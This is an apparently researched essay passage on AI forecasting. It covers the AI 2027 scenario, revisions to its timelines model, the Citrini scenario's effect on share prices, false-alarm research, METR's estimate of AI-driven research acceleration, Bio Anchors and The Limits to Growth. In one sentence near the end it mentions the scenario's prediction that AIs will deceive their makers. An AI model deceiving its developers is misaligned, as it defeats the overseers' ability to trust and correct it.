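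The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, gives leaders a different story to imitate. Rodriguez and Cox describe a deal in which the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. According to the podcast Lawfare, both countries also become extremely open about their AI research so that neither has to fear a secret lead. If stories can encourage a race, stories like this might encourage a deal, though the evidence for one effect is no better than for the other.

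### Citrini Research and the stock market

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small firm called Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as if looking back from June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, and those workers spend less. The companies lose revenue and replace more workers, until people start to default on their loans. Near the top, the firm described it as "a scenario, not a prediction". It drew millions of views.

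Share prices fell on the Monday. The figures for individual companies come from Vlastelica and Ford, in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most in 25 years*, and heise online's *Nervous stock markets* notes that IBM was not in the story:

| Company | Fall on 23 February | In Citrini's scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | No |
| DoorDash, American Express, KKR, Blackstone | 6% or more | Yes |
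| Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One, Apollo | 4% or more | Yes |

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1%. It rose 0.8% the next day (Rennison 2026, *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*), leaving it about 0.2% below where it started. IBM recovered only 3% and was still down about 10%.

IBM's fall had another likely cause. On the same Monday, the AI company Anthropic said that its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. The investor Nassim Taleb also warned of bankruptcies among software companies, and Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) mentions uncertainty about tariffs. Investors were already nervous. Software shares had fallen by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026).

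*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) can help separate these causes. It compares how 31 companies' shares moved from 23 to 25 February with the moves predicted by their usual relationship to a group of large software companies. Eight companies that sell or maintain old computer systems, including IBM, did about 6.4% worse than expected. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems did about 2.6% worse.

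The study connects these falls to Anthropic's announcements, which makes more sense for the sellers than for the users, because cheaper modernisation should save a bank money. Something else probably pushed the users' shares down, and Citrini's story is a good candidate. It predicted trouble for lenders and card companies, and it named American Express and Capital One, which are both among the sixteen. The tariff news could also have contributed, so the 2.6% does not measure the story's effect.

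Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which some listeners took for news of a Martian invasion. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938. Reporters in 2026 may also have exaggerated the scenario's effect, because they had a market fall to explain and a vivid story that seemed to explain it.

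Even so, the story probably moved some prices for at least a day, despite a clear disclaimer and without anything like the AI 2027 simulation. A trader who thinks a scenario is silly may still sell if they expect others to take it seriously, and no disclaimer can prevent that. AI 2027 avoided one source of trouble by inventing a company, OpenBrain, rather than singling out a real one, whereas Citrini gave investors a list of shares to sell.

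Publicity brought scrutiny here too, and much faster than it did for AI 2027. Within four days, Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal. Citadel noted that economists struggle to forecast employment even two months ahead, and that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. The rise in advertisements contradicts Citrini's description of the job market in early 2026, but it cannot show what will happen by 2028.

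### Revisions and false alarms

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts in public. Its April 2026 update came with the reminder "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Regular readers may admire this, but people who see only an occasional headline, some of them wrong, may decide that the group keeps changing its story and ignore its next warning.

A revised forecast isn't yet a false alarm, because the date hasn't passed. If the date passes without the event, how much trust the forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the forecaster is reliable or that the forecaster is an alarmist and the event had only a 3% chance. If the forecaster gave the event a 30% chance and it doesn't happen, the reader's confidence in them should fall from 50% to about 42%. If the reader misremembers the forecast as 90%, their confidence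 should fall to about 9%. Most of that larger drop comes from the error in memory, which a headline or title may have caused.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather warnings. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though they had a poor idea of how many false alarms there had been.

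Hurricane research is more reassuring. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied people in the Carolinas who had been ordered to evacuate for storms that missed them, and found that these false alarms had little influence on whether they left the next time. People can watch a hurricane on television for days before it arrives, so they can see that a warning was reasonable even if the storm turned away.

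*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Many false alarms made them trust the advice less and decide worse, but lowering the false-alarm rate slightly made no significant difference. Giving them the probability of frost helped more. This suggests that AI forecasters would do better to state a probability prominently than to choose a later date just to be safe.

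People can learn from dozens of tornado warnings, each of which sends them to a basement for perhaps half an hour. A warning about AI may come once in a career and require much more of them, so people might resent a single false one for longer. A false warning would also hurt other forecasters. If 2027 passes uneventfully, an official may dismiss a different group that warns about 2032 using a better model, although that group had no say in the publicity for AI 2027. Forecasters therefore have a reason to be more careful about publicity than their own reputations would require.

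### Probabilities in policy

Some critics think officials should not use such numbers at all. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI causing human extinction rest on personal judgement, because there are no comparable past cases and no accepted theory. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from past impacts and physics. Narayanan and Kapoor consider personal judgement too weak a basis for restricting what other people may do, because a government owes those people reasons they could accept.

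They also point out that the judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups' estimates.

A good record on ordinary questions may not help much with rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent, unlikely disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of them happens, we still can't be confident who was right, because that is the most likely result if the second forecaster is right and has a 37% chance if the first is. For superhuman AI, there are no earlier cases on which to score forecasters.

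This argument is weaker against the timelines model than against a probability of extinction. METR's measurements give a forecaster some data on AI progress, and within a few years everyone will know whether a superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027. But officials care about AI 2027 because of what happens after that, and for those events AI 2027 relies on judgement. An official who hears about the measured trend and the deaths in the same story may take the evidence for the trend as evidence for the deaths too.

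Scott Alexander had defended this kind of number a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability is a convenient way to say how likely someone thinks an event is, and doesn't have to convey how much evidence they have. "Fairly unlikely" would rest on the same judgement and be harder to compare with other people's estimates. That is a good reason for forecasters to give each other probabilities. It is less help to an official who has to justify a costly rule to the people it affects and needs to know how much evidence supports the number, though doing nothing also needs a justification.

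Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as AI 2027. They recommend policies that make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. In November 2025 people from both sides wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project shared on its blog. They still disagreed about how soon AI would transform the world. But they agreed that AI companies should be more transparent, that governments should build the expertise to follow the companies' work, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad enough for governments to watch for one.

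## Whether later events can vindicate a weak model

titotal's first plan was to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. By December 2026 the scenario had been public for 20 months. Some of its predictions had failed, but on one of the most important points AI research seemed to be moving faster than in the story. How much credit the timelines model deserves for this depends on what exactly turned out right.

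Suppose a commuter predicts that snow will delay the 8.15 train, and the train is 20 minutes late, but only because the driver overslept. The commuter was right about the delay but wrong about its cause, so the same reasoning is a poor guide to the next snowy day. If the commuter had also built a spreadsheet that converts centimetres of snow into minutes of delay, the late train would be no reason to trust the spreadsheet either.

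The story in AI 2027 is right if events happen roughly as it describes, at roughly the time it gives. The timelines model is right if its equations and inputs describe how AI improves, and the forecasters' reasoning is right if AI improves for the reasons they gave. In early 2024, for example, Kokotajlo thought a lot more training on long tasks might be enough for the next big step. He could be right about that even if the model's 10% rule is wrong.

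### One outcome is weak evidence

Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for every day of a town's wet season, another gives 50%, and you start out trusting them equally. If it rains tomorrow, your confidence in the first forecaster should rise only from 50% to 58%. It should reach about 70% if it rains on 7 of the next 10 days, and about 98% if it rains on 35 of the next 50.

The first superhuman coder can arrive only once, so its arrival date provides only one test of a forecast. With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon model originally gave about a 55% chance that one would arrive by the end of 2027, and about 30% after the 2025 corrections. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two versions would end up 65% confident in the original if a superhuman coder arrived by then, and 61% confident in the corrected version if it didn't. An arrival by then would therefore slightly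 favour the version with the bug, but it wouldn't justify restoring the bug.

A month-by-month story has an advantage here, since it contains many predictions that people can check early.

### Grading the story's first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the story's numbers for 2025 with what happened. It expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means the world is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. In the story, for example, AI companies reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which is a pace of about a third.

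Averaging by category showed the world moving at 58% to 66% of the story's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered those two figures less informative, but the spread shows how much the result depends on the method.

Progress was slowest on some of the measures that matter most. The authors had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They estimated that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. The AI Futures Project explained that part of this gap arose because its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. It now thought AIs helped about as much at the end of the year as it had originally believed they did at the start. Revenue was closer to the forecast, with OpenAI's reaching an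 annual rate of about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion.

METR's time horizons were on schedule compared with a typical model run in which AI develops as fast as in the story, having moved at 1.04 times its pace. But they had moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve on the website, so people who treated that curve as the forecast would have concluded that AI was falling behind.

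An outside check from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favourable. It found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and called the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated". This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because being a month late after about six months is a pace of around 80%. The check also acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. One was that AI agents would be able to order a takeaway but few people would use them. A correct prediction earns a forecaster credit only if rival forecasters would have got it wrong, and in April 2025 few people who followed AI would have predicted that agents would be reliable by the middle of the year.

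By July 2026 the group's preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of that increase may only reflect the removal of several old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which AIs had lagged. The update also called the story's mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss". China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as far as the group could tell, and the leading American companies were not as secure as the story's OpenBrain. The story was most wrong about how much the public cared about AI.

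The authors should have expected a pace of 75%, since Alexander had presented the story on Astral Codex Ten as faster than about four in five possible futures. The grades therefore reflect quite well on the story, but they provide little evidence about the timelines model, which did not produce the story's dates.

### Later, then earlier again

The forecasters' own medians moved much more than the grades did. AI Futures Project has published a history of them up to January 2026, and its quarterly updates continue it:

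| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
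| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland pushed his date back in July 2025 because of the corrections to the timelines model and a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He then pushed it back further because of early results from the AI Futures Model.

The revisions changed direction in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that coding had progressed faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5, the figure he had used in the original model. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AIs would need to automate coding from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.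 That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate.

Forecasters can reasonably revise in both directions. If they use evidence well, they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would have a reason to make it now. But the size of these revisions shows how uncertain the forecasts were. Lifland's median for AGI moved by about four years in nine months, then moved much of the way back within a year.

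In August the group felt somewhat more confident, because its three ways of estimating when AIs would automate coding gave similar answers, an agreement that struck Kokotajlo. The method the group trusted most starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled their speed, that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20, and that the part of the uplift above 1 doubled every five months. That part had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. Each of the three inputs was a judgement, and the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously chosen them to confirm its existing views.

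### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

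Five days later, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of AI 2027. The new AI Futures Model forecasts they had published less than three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with the inputs of Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress.

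A factor of 1.7 requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explained why in her own post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raised her estimate of the required speed-up in labour to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of 12.

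If Kokotajlo's August calculation used a factor of 10 instead of 2, full automation of coding would be 5 months away instead of 21. The comparison is loose, since Cotra's figure covers all research work at one company and Kokotajlo's covers coding. But it shows how strongly the agreement between the three methods depended on guesses about the present.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it, and METR thinks much of it can be interpreted in several ways. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of the range, the AI Futures Model may not have been far off.

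### A better model and a worse answer

If METR's central estimate is right, a story whose date came from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024 did better on this point than a model the group built with much more data and then repeatedly improved.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model gave later dates than the old one in large part because it assumed less help from AI along the way. That assumption later turned out to be wrong. The forecasters had good grounds for the change at the time, including METR's experiment with programmers, but a well-supported change can still make a forecast less accurate.

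It would be a mistake to conclude that the old model was sound. Cotra's estimate implies that AI has made algorithms improve two to three times as fast. In Lifland's version of the old model, the original code and the corrected code give these speed-ups on the way to a superhuman coder:

| Progress towards a superhuman coder | With the bug | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the way | 2.5 | 1.6 |
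| 60% of the way | 3.8 | 2.3 |

Her estimate fits the version with the bug if Anthropic is 40% of the way there, and the corrected version if it is 60% of the way there. Nobody knows how far along Anthropic is, so the new evidence cannot distinguish even between these two versions.

AI 2027 also benefits from being compared with forecasts that were mostly too slow. Any aggressive forecast looks good in that comparison, including one reached by bad reasoning. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters most of all. Before METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Kokotajlo deserves some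 credit for expecting fast progress when many experts did not, but less than he would for being right where other aggressive forecasters were wrong.

The failed model was useful in one way the story was not, because it gave the acceleration a probability. The group could therefore see that something it had considered very unlikely had apparently happened, and it went looking for the fault. With only the story to check, the group might have taken the same news as confirmation.

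Lifland and colleagues listed several possible explanations but could not settle on any. They also kept the model's equations, discarded every run that did not match METR's estimate, and used the remaining runs to estimate a new date. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AIs alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

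Discarding those runs makes sense if the model is right and events are following one of its less likely paths. If the equations are wrong, the remaining runs may match METR's figure by accident and be useless for predicting what comes next. The group did warn at the start of its post that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, which was a plainer caveat than readers got in April 2025.

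### What the November forecast leaves open

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raised two objections. First, METR studied the automation of AI research, so its report is no evidence against the view that AIs will get stuck after that point for lack of data about everything else. Second, he thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, since METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause. If he is right, the story could be right about the pace but partly wrong about the cause.

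The story's main events, from the automation of coding onwards, have not happened yet. On 1 December 2026, Lifland was still estimating how far various measures would delay the automation of AI research, and he quoted Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI could not yet build its own successors without human help. Events so far do not test whether AIs will deceive their makers as the story describes, or whether a company would keep going after finding out.

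Some of these forecasts may never be properly tested. Since August the group has forecast when milestones would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Those dates are useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down. But if companies or governments do slow it down, a missed milestone will not show that the forecast was wrong. If AI 2027 helped persuade them to do so, its influence would also make its accuracy harder to judge.

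### A story without a simulation

Kokotajlo's reputation rested largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He imagined 2022, took that as given, imagined 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He published no simulation with the story.

Much of it has held up. He foresaw AIs that reason in written steps, systems that combine several language models, training runs costing $100 million, export restrictions on AI chips, and a wave of disappointing apps built on language models. But he expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been.

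When asked later how he had done it, Kokotajlo said the best way to make unusually good predictions was to pay attention to the right things while nobody else was, then extrapolate in fairly basic ways. He recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought the story was about right when it came out. So part of his advantage was knowing what a few insiders already knew, which was less of an advantage by 2025, when far more people were following AI closely.

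Kokotajlo's record supports trusting his judgement about the next few years of AI, with or without a model. But it is only one story, and it drew attention partly because it turned out well, while the failed stories of 2021 are mostly forgotten. His AGI forecasts were also less steady than the story might suggest, with his median moving from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020 and 2029 in 2021. Kokotajlo himself regarded AI 2027 as more speculative than the 2021 story, because an intelligence explosion begins halfway through it and nobody has observed one.

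### Bio Anchors

Cotra, whose arithmetic helped to explain METR's findings, circulated a famous forecast in 2020 while working for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Her long report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

The model first estimates how much computation the training would take, using biology to set the range. The low end is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and the high end is all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. These differ by a factor of about 10^17, so Cotra spread her probability over them and several estimates in between. The model then projects how fast computing gets cheaper, how much companies will spend, and how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed. Her median date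 was around 2050.

Scott Alexander reviewed the model in 2026. He concluded, as quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 3.7 and growth of 200% multiplies it by 243, so by 2025 a given amount of computing power could do about 65 times as much as the model implied.

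Cotra based her figure mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, the only study of its kind at the time. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year, but Cotra assumed a slower rate.

A less charitable explanation is that 2050 was a respectable date in 2020, and that she would have adjusted something else to keep it if she had used a faster estimate of algorithmic progress. Two years later she changed several parts of the model and moved her median to 2040, mostly because of further thought rather than new events. This shows that she had room to adjust the model, but not that she used it to reach a date she wanted. The lack of other studies is a simpler explanation for the mistake.

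Bio Anchors is in some ways the opposite of AI 2027. Its structure was careful and two of its three projections were good, yet its date now looks decades too late. Because Cotra set out each part separately, Alexander could identify the part that failed, and other forecasters could replace it and keep the rest. A reader who relied on the date would still have been badly misled.

### The Limits to Growth

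The closest precedent for combining a simple model with a popular story is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, officials and scientists, commissioned the work from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The book sold millions of copies. The full technical report on its model, World3, came out in 1974, two years after the book.

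World3 simulates five global quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Some of what factories produce is used to build more factories, so industry grows exponentially. But as resources run down, extracting them takes a larger share of the world's industrial capital. In the model, that share is 5% while at least 60% of the original resources remain, 10% when half remain, and 50% when 30% remain. This leaves too little capital to replace worn-out factories. Industry shrinks, farms lose the fertiliser and machinery they depend on, and population falls. In the book's "standard run", this happens well before 2100.

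The team assumed that resources would last 250 years at the rate people used them in 1970. If use grows by 4% a year, the supply runs out in about 60 years, and doubling it adds only another 16. As with AI 2027's superexponential curve, the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of growth, so a large change in an uncertain input hardly moves it. When the team doubled the resources in World3, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

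Economists were scathing. In 1973 William Nordhaus, whose own climate model Pindyck later attacked on similar grounds, published *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, a critique of the engineer Jay Forrester's model, from which World3 grew. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from data, and that it left out technological progress and prices. When copper becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had compared individual relationships in the model with data that reflected several causes at once.

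A group at the University of Sussex examined both models in *Models of Doom* (1973). They found that the collapse depended on assuming fixed limits. If people found resources, recycled them and controlled pollution slightly better every year, growth could continue. The Limits team answered that technology does not improve by itself, and that endless improvement was an assumption too. Two of the Sussex researchers, Cole and Curnow, also ran Forrester's model backwards and got an implausible past. Half a century later, titotal ran the timelines model backwards too.

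*The Limits to Growth* described its graphs as "not exact predictions" and said they showed only how the system tended to behave. Yet it also said that, if trends continued, the "most probable result" was a sudden and uncontrollable decline within a hundred years, which a reader could fairly take as a forecast. Some critics misread the book and declared it refuted when the world had not run out of oil or metals by the 1990s, although its standard run showed no collapse by then.

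In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner compared World3 with thirty years of data and found that the standard run matched well. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and four of the model's scenarios. The two that fitted best were the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and the run that assumed rapid technological progress, which ends in a much milder decline.

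These comparisons support the model less than the headlines suggested. Up to about 2020, the scenarios mostly show the same things rising, and a much simpler model could have predicted that population and industry would keep growing. For resources and pollution, which drive the collapse, no measurements correspond exactly to the model's variables, so Herrington used substitutes such as carbon dioxide and plastic production. The book became famous for the turn from growth to decline, but the two best-fitting scenarios separate only after the data end.
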